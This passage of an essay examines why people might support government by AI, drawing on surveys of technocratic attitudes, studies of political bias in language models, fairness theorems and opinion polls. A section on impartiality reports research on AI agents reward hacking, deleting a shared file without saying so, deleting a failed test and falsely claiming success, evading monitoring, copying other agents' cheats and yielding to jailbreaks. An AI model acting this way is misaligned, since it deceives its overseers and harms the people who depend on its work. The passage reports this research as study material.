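A preference for aggressive leaders mattered far more. The survey asked whether leaders must sometimes bend the rules for "people like you", attack their rivals' reputations or shut down news organisations that undermine American values. People who most favoured such leaders scored 0.38 higher on support for rule by experts and decisive action than those who least favoured them. Among people who rejected such leaders, discomfort with argument was not associated with more support for this kind of rule.

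Many respondents who appeared to want a neutral official may therefore have wanted someone to fight for their side. An AI that treated everyone alike would disappoint them. But the size of the link is uncertain, because both measures are based on how often people agree with statements, and some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. The researchers acknowledge that answers from 2018 cannot show what Americans meant in 1998.

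### How many people favour rule by experts

European researchers usually call the same wish a technocratic attitude. For years they measured it with the question Foa and Mounk used, about experts making decisions instead of the government. The answers make technocracy look very popular. König cites 2008 figures in which support ranged from 20 to 90 per cent across the European Union and exceeded half in 19 of 27 countries. An LSE blog article (2016) gives later figures, including 83 per cent in Poland, 84 per cent in Romania and more than half in the United States. In Cyprus, support rose from under 30 per cent in 2008 to about 54 per cent in 2015.

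In *Technocratic attitudes*, Bertsou and Pastorella (2017) studied why some people want unelected experts to decide. They found that one reason was distrust of representative institutions, as we would expect if distrust of politicians leads people to support rule by AI. Another was doubt about the merits of democracy. Past experience of authoritarian rule by a party also helped to explain why technocracy was so much more popular in some countries than in others.

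One trouble with the question is that respondents may not have the same experts in mind, as the LSE article points out. Another is that "experts, not government" may attract anyone who is annoyed with the government. Bertsou and Caramani (2020), in *People Haven’t Had Enough of Experts*, therefore developed a longer set of questions, which they used in nine European countries. It covers three attitudes that a committed technocrat should hold together:

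- **Expertise** is the belief that knowledge and evidence can identify the best solution to a problem.
- **Elitism** is the belief that a capable few should guide society on behalf of people who lack the skills.
- **Anti-politics** is the view that politicians are incompetent or corrupt, and that elections and debates get in the way of good decisions.

The researchers used latent class analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of people with similar patterns of answers, rather than simply adding up the scores. It estimates each person's probability of belonging to each group, and researchers then assign people to their most likely one. *The ideological profile of the technocratic citizen* (Bertsou, Caramani and Koedam, 2024) describes the groups identified by this method in a later survey of nine Western democracies. Technocratic citizens score high on all three attitudes (support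 for expertise, anti-politics and elitism) and low on populism. Populist citizens also want expertise and dislike politics, but they score low on elitism. "Party-democratic" citizens, who are comfortable with ordinary party politics, score low on both anti-politics and populism. Several other groups gave middling or inconsistent answers.

By this stricter measure, about 12 per cent of people in the original nine countries were technocratic, rising to 13–20 per cent in southern and eastern Europe. That is a sizeable minority, but far smaller than the majorities in the older surveys. Most people who like the idea of experts deciding do not also believe that a capable elite should rule. The structure of these attitudes seems durable. According to the University of St. Gallen's *Technocratic attitudes in Europe and the US* (2025), it stayed the same through the Covid-19 pandemic, when experts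 were unusually prominent.

Technocratic citizens trust politics less than party-democratic citizens do but more than populists do, so distrust alone does not identify them. Someone who has lost all faith in politicians is more likely to resemble a populist than a technocratic citizen. Technocratic citizens are also more educated and more interested in politics than populists are.

Technocratic citizens have policy preferences of their own. Bertsou and colleagues found that they were further to the left on economic questions than mainstream voters. The researchers had expected them to favour free markets, as many technocratic institutions have done since the 1980s. These citizens may want experts to decide partly because they expect the experts to agree with them. If so, their support could fade when the experts cut a benefit they value.

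### Designing a policy and deciding on it

Government by experts can mean that they draft a law, vote on it or put it into practice. Bertsou separated these stages in an experiment that König cites. People in seven European countries chose between two ways of making policy on an issue such as climate change or immigration. Bertsou randomly varied which bodies designed the policy, made the decision and carried it out, to estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

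People were 9 percentage points more likely to choose a process if independent experts, rather than the national government, designed the policy. Putting experts instead of a parliamentary committee in charge of carrying it out had an effect of the same size. People with low or medium trust in politics showed these preferences. But experts were no more popular than parliament for making the decision itself, and a referendum was about 5 points more popular than either. The exception was climate change, where experts were 7.5 points more popular than parliament.

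Bertsou concluded that the standard question greatly overstates support for letting experts decide. People in the experiment were as willing to leave the decision to experts as to parliament, so the results don't show that they object to experts deciding. But distrustful people mostly showed no preference for giving experts the final say. AI rule would give that final say to AI, so enthusiasm for expert advice is a poor guide to how many people would want AI rule.

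### Opposite complaints about political parties

Populists and technocrats can both want to bypass politicians while disagreeing about what politicians have done wrong. Caramani explains this through two demands on political parties. Parties should be responsive, doing what voters want, and responsible, making good decisions for the long term even when voters dislike them.

In Caramani's account, populists accuse parties of losing touch with the people, while technocrats accuse them of following public opinion too closely to win elections. For example, if a government announced a higher pension age and dropped the plan after bad polls, a populist would say that politicians should never have proposed something the public did not want. A technocrat would say that they gave in to the public when the pension system needed the money.

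Technocrats think that voters know too little to take part, while populists mobilise them behind a leader. In practice, the leader may be as free to act as the experts, because questioning the leader can be treated as opposing the people, and questioning the experts as opposing the correct answer.

Caramani compared ideal types, but real citizens mix them. Bertsou and Caramani were surprised to find that populists strongly favored expertise even though they rejected the idea of an elite. A populist might see no contradiction in this, because an engineer who repairs a bridge the people voted for is carrying out their will.

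In *The Preferred Governing Actors of Populist Supporters*, Pilet, Vittori and colleagues (2024) tested the contrast on supporters of populist parties. In January 2022 they surveyed about 1,500 people in each of eight European countries. Respondents rated their feelings about each party from 0 to 100 and answered 21 questions about how government should work. The researchers combined the answers into scores for different kinds of decision-maker. The table shows how much each score changes as a person's feelings about a populist party go from 0 to 100, after allowing for education, income, left-right position and other differences.

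| Attitude | Left-wing populist parties | Right-wing populist parties |
|---|---|---|
| Negative view of elected politicians | +0.1 (not significant) | +0.4 |
| Support for citizens as deciders | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Support for scientific experts | +0.3 | +0.1 (not significant) |
| Support for business, military and religious leaders | +0.4 | +0.6 |

Supporters of both kinds of party wanted citizens to have more influence, as Caramani's account of populism implies they would. Only supporters of the left-wing parties clearly wanted more power for scientists. The timing may have affected this result. The survey took place during the pandemic, when the right was often hostile to medical advice, and most of the questions about experts mentioned scientists or doctors.

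The support for generals, business people and clergy is harder to explain, because they don't represent the popular will any more than scientists do. Disaffected voters may like anyone from outside party politics, which would be encouraging for advocates of AI rule. But supporters of left-wing populist parties favoured these outsiders without being clearly more hostile to politicians than other people were. Pilet and colleagues admit that they can't fully explain this support, and they doubt that populist supporters care enough about such preferences to change their vote.

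### An AI in place of the expert

An AI ruler would have some of the features that attract people to human experts, although König found that citizens with technocratic views are no more supportive of AI in politics than others. It would not need to belong to a party, raise campaign money or abandon a pension reform because an election was near. It would have no career to advance either, which should appeal to the people Hibbing and Theiss-Morse described, who resent officials for benefiting personally from their jobs.

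But a career also helps the public hold an expert accountable. A central banker who badly misjudges inflation may face hostile questions in parliament, lose the respect of colleagues and fail to win a second term. These risks give the banker a reason to be careful, and the public has someone to blame for a mistake. A government could switch off an AI that made the same mistake, but the AI would have no job or reputation to lose. People would have to blame the company that built it or the ministers who put it in charge, and they would need an election to punish the ministers.

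## The belief that a machine ruler would be impartial and incorruptible

The fourth step on the supposed path to AI rule is the belief that a machine would be impartial. The argument for it goes roughly like this:

1. A machine has no family, party or bank account, so it has no private interests to serve.
2. It applies the same rule to everyone.
3. People can inspect it, which they can't do with a politician's mind.
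4. So it would govern more fairly than politicians do.

The promise that Diella would help fight corruption in Albania rests on the first premise.

All three premises are true of a speed camera. It has no personal ties to drivers, it photographs every car above the limit, and engineers can test it against a car whose speed they know. People still argue about what the limit should be and why the cameras are in one district and not another. The camera can't settle these questions, which are the kind a machine ruler would have to answer.

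### How readily people credit machines with objectivity

In 2008 the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar coined the term "machine heuristic" for a mental shortcut in which people who notice that a machine has produced something tend to assume, without checking, that it is objective and unbiased. *Machine Heuristic* (Sundar and Kim, 2019) tested a version of this on 160 people booking a flight online. Participants were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one, and those who already believed that machines are more trustworthy were the most willing. Trusting a program with the tax system is a much bigger step than trusting it with a card number, but both kinds of trust may start from the belief that a program doesn't want anyone's money.

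The belief that machines are impartial also seems to soften people's reactions to unfair treatment. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did, largely because they were less likely to suspect the algorithm of prejudice. If the same is true of government, people might be less angry at an AI that treated a group badly than at a minister who did.

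Other evidence suggests that this goodwill is conditional. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) cites earlier research in which people judged human managers' fairness by their authority and algorithms' fairness by their efficiency and objectivity. It also cites research on "algorithm aversion", in which people quickly lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it was more accurate than a human. *In AI We Trust?* (Araujo and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 958 people in the Netherlands, who had mixed opinions on the fairness of automated decisions in general but often rated an AI's specific decisions as highly as a human expert's, or higher.

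### A ruler without private interests

A minister awarding a road contract may have a brother in the building trade and a party that needs donations. A program has no family or party and couldn't spend a bribe, so if it awards the contract badly, it won't be because the winner is a relative. Where clerks expect a payment for stamping a permit, having a program issue the permit removes the person who asks for the money. That would be a real gain even if the program made no better decisions than the clerk.

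The people who choose the program's goals and training data and write its standing instructions still have family and party ties. A construction firm that used to bribe the minister could try bribing them instead.

The chatbot Grok shows how easily an owner can change such instructions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported for Fortune that Grok's system prompt, the text that tells a chatbot how to behave in every conversation, had been revised to tell it to assume that some information from the media was biased. Users accused its owner, Elon Musk, of tilting it to the right. Grok had told one of them that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A few people can change a system prompt in a few minutes, whereas a minister who wanted every tax office to favour one party would need the help of thousands of officials, some of whom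 would probably tell a newspaper.

### Political leanings in current models

A model can also have political leanings its owner never asked for. These may come from the text it learned from or the people who rated its answers during training. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which 24 models from eight companies answered 30 political questions and more than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. The machine heuristic evidently has limits, since these people did not assume that a machine's views on politics were neutral. One of the researchers writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that people judged Grok to be the most left-wing of the models released by late summer 2025, so owners may change a model's instructions and still not get the politics they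 want.

*PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through 20 role-played scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven averaged between 19 and 39. Grok averaged about −8, but its scores varied so widely that its average was not significantly different from zero.

In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two AI models whom to vote for in the US midterm elections and told them to name one candidate without hedging. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, reports the results for 479 races, with each model answering three times per race. Among answers that named a Democrat or a Republican, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 (97 per cent), and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038 (92 per cent). The two models agreed in fewer than a tenth of the races, according to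 the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*.

These percentages leave out refusals, which made up about a fifth of GPT's answers and a quarter of Grok's. Grok refused more often when Convovo switched off web search and listed the candidates with their parties, declining all three times in 441 of the 479 races. OpenAI objected that Convovo had used OpenAI's developer interface and a prompt that demanded a recommendation, whereas the ChatGPT app declines to give one. Parikh replied that simple tricks got the apps to make much the same recommendations. Few people seem to ask for them. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 0.01 per cent of US conversations with its chatbot, Claude, included requests for advice on how to vote.

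OpenAI's objection is reasonable for a chatbot, which can stay neutral between candidates by refusing to choose. An AI that sets income tax has to choose a rate, and keeping the current rate favours whoever benefits from it.

An unbiased answer is also hard to define. For *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?*, Haman and Školník (2024) asked ChatGPT every day around the 2024 European elections to rate how strongly it would recommend voting for each party in the European Parliament. On a scale from 0 to 10, Green parties averaged 7.1 and the nationalist parties of the Identity and Democracy group averaged 2.8. They call this a bias. In its explanations, ChatGPT counted opposition to European integration against a party, although voters legitimately disagree on that issue, but it also counted threats to democratic institutions. Giving every party the same score would have meant treating such threats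 as irrelevant, which is also a political judgement.

### Aims that a system acquires in training

Even a machine whose owner had no agenda might pursue something other than the public good. Developers train AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, partly by rewarding work that passes an automatic check. An agent may learn to pass the check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. This is the closest thing to corruption that anyone has measured in machines, because the agent appears to do its assigned job while doing something else.

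Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The table gives five of the scores, the last from Faisal's article.

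| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

AI agents in general are not incorruptible, but the best of them rarely cheat in these tests, and a government could choose one of those. It would have to repeat the tests with every new version. Gray Swan's reports on the two Gemini 4 models are dated six days apart, yet one model cheated more than twice as often as the other. Even a benefits office whose agent cheated on only 0.8 per cent of 100,000 claims would mishandle 800 of them, although the real number would depend on how many claims offered a shortcut.

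Agents also cheat in real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software for people. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of sessions and evaded monitoring in a similar share. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests. A programmer can look for the missing test, but if an AI in charge of hospitals cut the waiting list by removing patients from it, the public might not find out for years.

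Cheating can also spread between agents, and a government would probably use many of them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with about 20,000 agents, some of which were shown a teammate's cheat. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of agents still cheated. The habit carried over to new problems, where 70 per cent of agents cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen no earlier work. A government might assign one agent to award contracts and another to audit them, but this would offer little protection if the auditor picked up the first agent's habits.

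Training can therefore produce behaviour that developers did not intend and users would reject, and a misaligned AI could come about in the same way. None of this shows, however, that these systems have a lasting aim of their own, such as staying in office.

Outsiders can also trick a machine into breaking its rules. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to do this. In November 2026, 0.3 per cent of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4 per cent succeeded against the least resistant. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 1,000 times at the lower rate would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who tried to bribe a minister that many times would probably be arrested.

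### One rule for everyone

Unlike a judge or a benefits officer, a simple program always gives the same answer when given the same facts. It doesn't get tired, and it treats the mayor's daughter like anyone else unless someone has programmed it to do otherwise.

Language models are not reliably impartial. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree most. With no information about who was asking, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. When the researchers added a sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the figure dropped to between 14 and 43 per cent. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat raised it to between 85 and 93 per cent.

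An official who changed their view of a policy after learning how a citizen voted would not be impartial. The designers of an AI ruler could withhold that information, but the system might guess it. Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer the person asking a question wanted to hear, without giving any hint of that person's politics. In 75 per cent of cases, the models picked the answer that Democrats favour.

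Even if engineers solve this problem and the system applies one rule to everybody, it can still be unfair to a group. In many cases no rule can be fair by every reasonable standard, which researchers proved after a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that in one Florida county COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants who did not reoffend. This was broadly correct, but so was the reply from the company behind COMPAS that a high score was about equally likely to be right for both groups.

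Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, explained how this could happen. Imagine a program that flags people for benefit fraud. Four quantities describe how it treats a group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who commit fraud.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who really are fraudsters.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of fraudsters the program misses.
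- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of honest people it flags by mistake.

Any three of these fix the fourth:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Now suppose that half of group A commits fraud and a fifth of group B does. The program is equally reliable for both groups in two ways. Its flags are right 80 per cent of the time (PPV = 0.8), and it misses 20 per cent of fraudsters (FNR = 0.2). With 1,000 people in each group, the numbers are as follows:

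| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | 500 | 200 |
| Fraudsters flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Honest people | 500 | 800 |
| Honest people flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The formula gives the same result, with 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. An honest person in group A is four times as likely to be falsely accused as one in group B. The program flags more people in group A because that group has more fraudsters. A fifth of the flags are mistakes in both groups, so group A also has more mistakes, and they fall on fewer honest people.

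The government could make false accusations equally common in both groups, but this would create a different inequality. If it lowered group A's rate to 5 per cent while keeping the flags equally accurate, the program would catch only 100 of the 500 fraudsters in group A, but still 160 of the 200 in group B. If it instead raised group B's rate to 20 per cent by flagging another 120 honest people, only half of the flags in group B would be correct.

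Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that give people a score. They considered three requirements. A score should mean the same thing in each group, so that 30 per cent of the people who score 30 per cent turn out to be fraudsters. Honest people should have the same average score in each group, and so should fraudsters. A program can meet all three only if each group has the same proportion of fraudsters or if it predicts perfectly. It can come close to meeting all three only if the proportions are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

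More computing power can't remove this conflict unless it makes prediction nearly perfect. Someone has to decide whether it is worse to accuse honest people in one group more often or to let more fraudsters in that group escape. The recorded base rates may also be wrong. If inspectors have always looked harder at group A, its recorded fraud will be too high relative to group B's, and a program that learns from those records will repeat the error.

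These results contradict the belief that algorithms are neutral. A program can be impartial in the sense that it ignores people's names and connections, but it can't be neutral between competing ideas of fairness.

### What inspection can reveal

Machines are easier to examine than people in one respect. A researcher can give a program the same case twice, changing only the applicant's sex, to see whether the decision changes, and can repeat this thousands of times. Törnberg and Schimmel collected 30,990 responses in this way, more than any member of parliament would agree to give.

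The law may not allow people to check how a machine reached its decision. Eric Loomis challenged his sentence in Wisconsin partly because the company behind COMPAS treated its formula as a trade secret, so he could not check how it had scored him. In 2016 the state's supreme court upheld the use of the score, with warnings about its limits. A government that bought its decision-making system from a private company could likewise leave citizens unable to check how it made decisions about them.

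Even full access to a system doesn't guarantee a clear answer about whether it is neutral. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a popular political questionnaire in 14 languages, sampling 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other details. Most of the models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the result depended heavily on the language, the phrasing of the instructions and the format of the answers. The researchers also found that a model choosing answers at random would on average score as a perfect centrist. An inspector who relied on the questionnaire could therefore certify a system as neutral when its answers were random.

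Cheating is also hard to detect. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an AI system to read records of what other AI agents did and flag any rule-breaking. Its researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, but still treat their results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Inspectors of an AI ruler would have the same difficulty, and would also need the authority to act on what they found.

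### The comparison with real politicians

Supporters of AI rule can accept most of these criticisms and answer that politicians are worse, so even a biased and occasionally dishonest AI could be an improvement. Politicians also have leanings, change their message to suit the audience and manipulate performance targets. In 2014 it emerged that staff at a veterans' hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, had kept secret waiting lists to hide long delays. The fairness theorems also apply to human officials, who usually make the same trade-offs without calculating them.

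This reply is strongest for decisions where people agree on the goal. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with New York judges in deciding which defendants to release before trial. In a simulation, the algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 25 per cent while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed up to 42 per cent fewer people without increasing crime. It could have reduced racial disparities at the same time. These figures come from past cases, not a working court, but they are good evidence that a flawed algorithm can outperform flawed humans at a well-defined task. Checking permits and spotting suspicious bids for contracts may be similar.

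There is much less evidence about politicians. They spend much of their time on questions such as what the law is for, which judges don't decide when they rule on bail. No one has put members of a parliament through Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, so it is impossible to say whether they would cheat in more or fewer than 0.8 per cent of runs.

The comparison should also include the institutions around politicians. A council has members from several parties, who have reasons to expose one another's favours, and voters usually know which party each member belongs to. A single AI system would apply the same leaning to every decision, and its owner could change that leaning without telling anyone. Using several systems from different companies would help, but people would have to decide which to include and how to resolve disagreements between them. GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 disagreed in more than nine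 races out of ten, so Democrats and Republicans would have good reason to fight over which systems to use.

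## How many people say they would let AI govern

In published polls, the share of people who say they would let AI govern ranges from under 4 per cent to 75 per cent. Opinion differs between countries and age groups, but much of the spread comes from how pollsters worded their questions and recruited respondents.

### European surveys in 2019 and 2021

IE University in Spain ran two early surveys before ChatGPT existed. One of them, *European Tech Insights 2019*, surveyed 2,576 adults in eight countries in January 2019 and asked how they felt about "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of the country". A quarter were somewhat or totally in favour. Support ranged from 19 per cent in Portugal to 43 per cent in the Netherlands.

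The eight national figures average 29 per cent rather than 25, probably because they leave out people who skipped the question. About 14 per cent gave no answer to another question in the survey. If the same share skipped this one, 25 per cent of all respondents would be 29 per cent of those who answered.

The university's press release went further than the question, which had not mentioned politicians. It was titled *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*. Someone could want an AI to decide where to build power stations and still want ministers to decide everything else.

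IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* surveyed 2,769 adults in nine European countries, China and the United States in January 2021. It asked about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and "giving those seats to an artificial intelligence algorithm", which would use people's data to maximise their interests. In Europe, 51 per cent were in favour, 16 per cent of them strongly so. Support was 75 per cent in China and 40 per cent in the United States. More than 60 per cent of Europeans aged 25 to 34 liked the idea, while most of those over 55 did not. There was no "don't know" option, so people with no opinion had to pick a side.

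European support seems to have doubled in two years, from 25 to 51 per cent. The results for the six countries in both surveys suggest another explanation:

| Country | 2019: AI makes important decisions | 2021: AI gets seats in a smaller parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 43% | 44% |
| United Kingdom | 31% | 31% |
| Germany | 31% | 46% |
| Italy | 28% | 59% |
| Spain | 26% | 66% |
| France | 25% | 52% |

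Support hardly changed in Britain and the Netherlands but rose by 40 points in Spain. The samples were small, at about 250 people per country in 2021, but chance could explain only a fraction of that rise. The second question more likely attracted Spaniards for reasons that had little to do with AI. It proposed both cutting the number of politicians and giving their seats to AI, so people who only wanted fewer politicians could say yes. Such cuts can be popular on their own. In September 2020, four months before the survey, about 70 per cent of voters in an Italian referendum approved reducing parliament from 945 elected members to 600.

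Other answers in the 2021 survey support this reading. Only 30 per cent of Europeans preferred an AI to a human for deciding people's welfare payments, and only 15 per cent preferred a robot driver for a taxi ride home. König's German respondents were more willing to accept AI in routine administration than in politics, which makes sense if they were thinking about how much they trusted AI. Europeans in the IE survey appeared more willing to accept it in politics, which makes more sense if many of them were thinking about parliament.

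An algorithm with some of the seats would also have much less power than an AI ruler, because the human members could outvote it. IE University nevertheless announced that one in two Europeans wanted to "replace national MPs with robots".

### American voters under 40

The 41 per cent result for young American voters comes from a poll by Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. Rasmussen questioned 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 between 31 October and 2 November 2025. It asked whether, if AI continues to improve, they would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and give an advanced AI system control of most public policy decisions. Opposition was higher, at 49 per cent, and 10 per cent were not sure. Opponents also felt more strongly, with 34 per cent strongly opposed and 20 per cent strongly in favour.

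Two further questions went beyond ordinary lawmaking. Thirty-six per cent of respondents favoured revising the Constitution so that an AI could determine people's rights, including rights to speech, religious practice and property, and 35 per cent favoured giving an AI control of the world's largest militaries. Fifty-six per cent opposed each proposal.

Support on the question about lawmakers varied widely between groups, according to the pollster's breakdown published with Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025). About half of voters under 30 were in favour, compared with 27 per cent of those aged 35 to 39. Support was 46 per cent among men and 37 per cent among women. It was 59 per cent among Hispanic voters, 49 per cent among black voters and 33 per cent among white voters. Conservatives were about twice as likely as liberals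 to be in favour, at 55 and 28 per cent.

Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute attributed the results to young people's disillusionment with failing institutions, but the breakdown by presidential approval fits this explanation poorly. Among voters who strongly approved of President Trump's performance, 57 per cent supported AI control of policy, compared with 24 per cent of those who strongly disapproved. Trump's supporters may still have been angry with Congress or federal agencies.

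The wording probably raised all three figures. The pollster told people that many Americans were unhappy with the effectiveness of officials, agencies and politicians before asking about lawmakers, and that many were dissatisfied with the Constitution and the Supreme Court before asking about rights. It gave no reason to reject either proposal. The military question also included a reason to agree, since it said the purpose was to reduce the number of people who die in war. In an interview on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, Kendal acknowledged that some respondents may have taken this at face value.

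The pollster could have measured the effect of the introductions by leaving them out for half the sample. It published results for only one version, so the number of points they added is unknown. The Washington Times (2025) left out the sentence about unhappy Americans and began its quotation of the question about lawmakers at "If AI continues to improve", so its readers might not have known about the introduction.

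Heartland, the sponsor, presents the results as a warning. Rasmussen Reports quotes Kendal as calling them evidence of an "AI strong man mentality" and a danger to personal liberty, and a column in The Blaze used the polling to warn of socialism combined with an "all-seeing AI". High figures make these warnings more alarming, so Heartland has a reason to favour wording that produces high figures, though this doesn't prove that anyone chose the wording for that reason.

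### Trusting a chatbot and wanting it to decide

The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* covers the 2025 surveys in which 58 per cent of respondents trusted chatbots more than elected representatives and 37 per cent thought AI could make better decisions. More than 6,000 people in 70 countries took part over seven rounds. The Collective Intelligence Project reported at the time that the share who thought AI could make better decisions rose slightly in each of three rounds between March and August.

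Each round of the Collective Intelligence Project's survey had only about 1,000 participants across 70 countries. That averages about 14 people per country, far too few to show what Brazilians or Germans think. Participants also needed internet access, so the results are better evidence about people who are online than about the world's population, although the project calls its sample representative of the globe.

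The 58 per cent figure is a comparison, so a low opinion of politicians raises it as much as a high opinion of chatbots does. GovTech's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?* reports that in a November 2025 poll of 1,501 American adults, 37 per cent trusted AI searches to provide reliable information and 31 per cent trusted information from the US government. More people trusted AI than the government, even though most did not say they trusted AI.

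People can believe that AI could make better decisions without wanting it to make them. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans to imagine an AI tool with a proven record of reading medical scans more accurately than humans. Only 3 per cent would rely on the AI alone, while 14 per cent would rely on a human alone and 81 per cent wanted both. Those who wanted both may have expected a doctor to catch some of the AI's mistakes, which would be a sensible reason.

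The Collective Intelligence Project's 2026 survey had a similar gap in politics. Only 3.7 per cent wanted AI to decide for their community, but ten times as many thought it could decide better than their representatives.

### Polls of whole countries

The best comparison for the Heartland poll is Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). In June 2025, Pew asked about 5,000 American adults whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in various activities, including "making decisions about how to govern the country". For governing, 4 per cent wanted AI to play a big role, 23 per cent a small role and 60 per cent no role. Most of the rest were unsure.

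Pew found support for some government uses of AI. At least three in ten respondents wanted it to have a big role in looking for fraud in benefit claims. They were less keen on letting it choose jurors: 33 per cent wanted it to have some role and 47 per cent wanted it to have none.

A "role" in making decisions could include giving advice, so the 27 per cent who wanted some role for AI include people who would never let it overrule a politician. Anyone who wanted AI to control most policy would presumably have chosen "a big role", so the Pew figure to compare with Heartland's 41 per cent is 4 per cent. Age explains some of the gap, because Pew surveyed adults of all ages. Heartland also asked about a future AI that had continued to improve, and someone might reject today's AI but accept a better one. The remaining differences are in how the pollsters introduced the question and found their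 respondents.

More recent national polls have mostly asked about narrower matters than AI rule:

- In a poll of 1,099 American adults from 31 March to 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 32 per cent trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, and 23 per cent trusted it to make ethical ones.
- In Britain in December 2025, YouGov found that 18 per cent trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions, and 72 per cent would not trust AI to act on their behalf without approval.
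- In Germany, acatech's *TechnikRadar 2026* (2026) concluded from a national survey that people accept AI as a tool but not as a decision-maker.

The Hill's *Majority of voters don’t want government to make decisions using AI* reports on a poll of American voters conducted for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns on AI policy. In the poll, 31 per cent agreed that the government should use AI to decide who is eligible for benefits such as unemployment assistance and small business loans, and 55 per cent disagreed. Politicians have already made the rules for these decisions, so voters who oppose using AI to apply the rules seem unlikely to want it to write them.

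The table gives the main results. The questions are in shortened form.

| Survey | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IE University | January 2019 | 2,576 adults, 8 European countries | Let an AI make important decisions about running the country? | 25% in favour |
| IE University | January 2021 | 2,769 adults, 9 European countries, China and the US | Cut the number of parliamentarians and give their seats to an algorithm? | Europe 51%, China 75%, US 40% in favour |
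| Collective Intelligence Project | 2025 | Over 6,000 people, 70 countries, about 1,000 per round | Could AI make better decisions for you than your government representatives? | 37% agreed |
| Pew Research Center | June 2025 | About 5,000 US adults | What role should AI play in decisions about governing the country? | 4% big, 23% small, 60% none |
| Rasmussen Reports | October–November 2025 | 1,496 likely US voters under 40 | Take power from most lawmakers and give an advanced AI control of most policy? | 41% for, 49% against |

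These surveys can't show whether support for AI rule is growing, because no two of them used the same question. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on public attitudes to AI and found a general lack of high-quality studies that track opinion over time. They also warned that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing.

### Who answers online surveys

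Pew chooses home addresses at random and invites people who live there to join its panel (The Next Web, 2026). Almost anyone could receive an invitation, including people who would never look for a survey. Members of an opt-in panel usually volunteer, often for a reward. IE University used SurveyMonkey's online panel in 2019 and Netquest's panels in 2021. Both companies gave people small sums or gifts for taking part.

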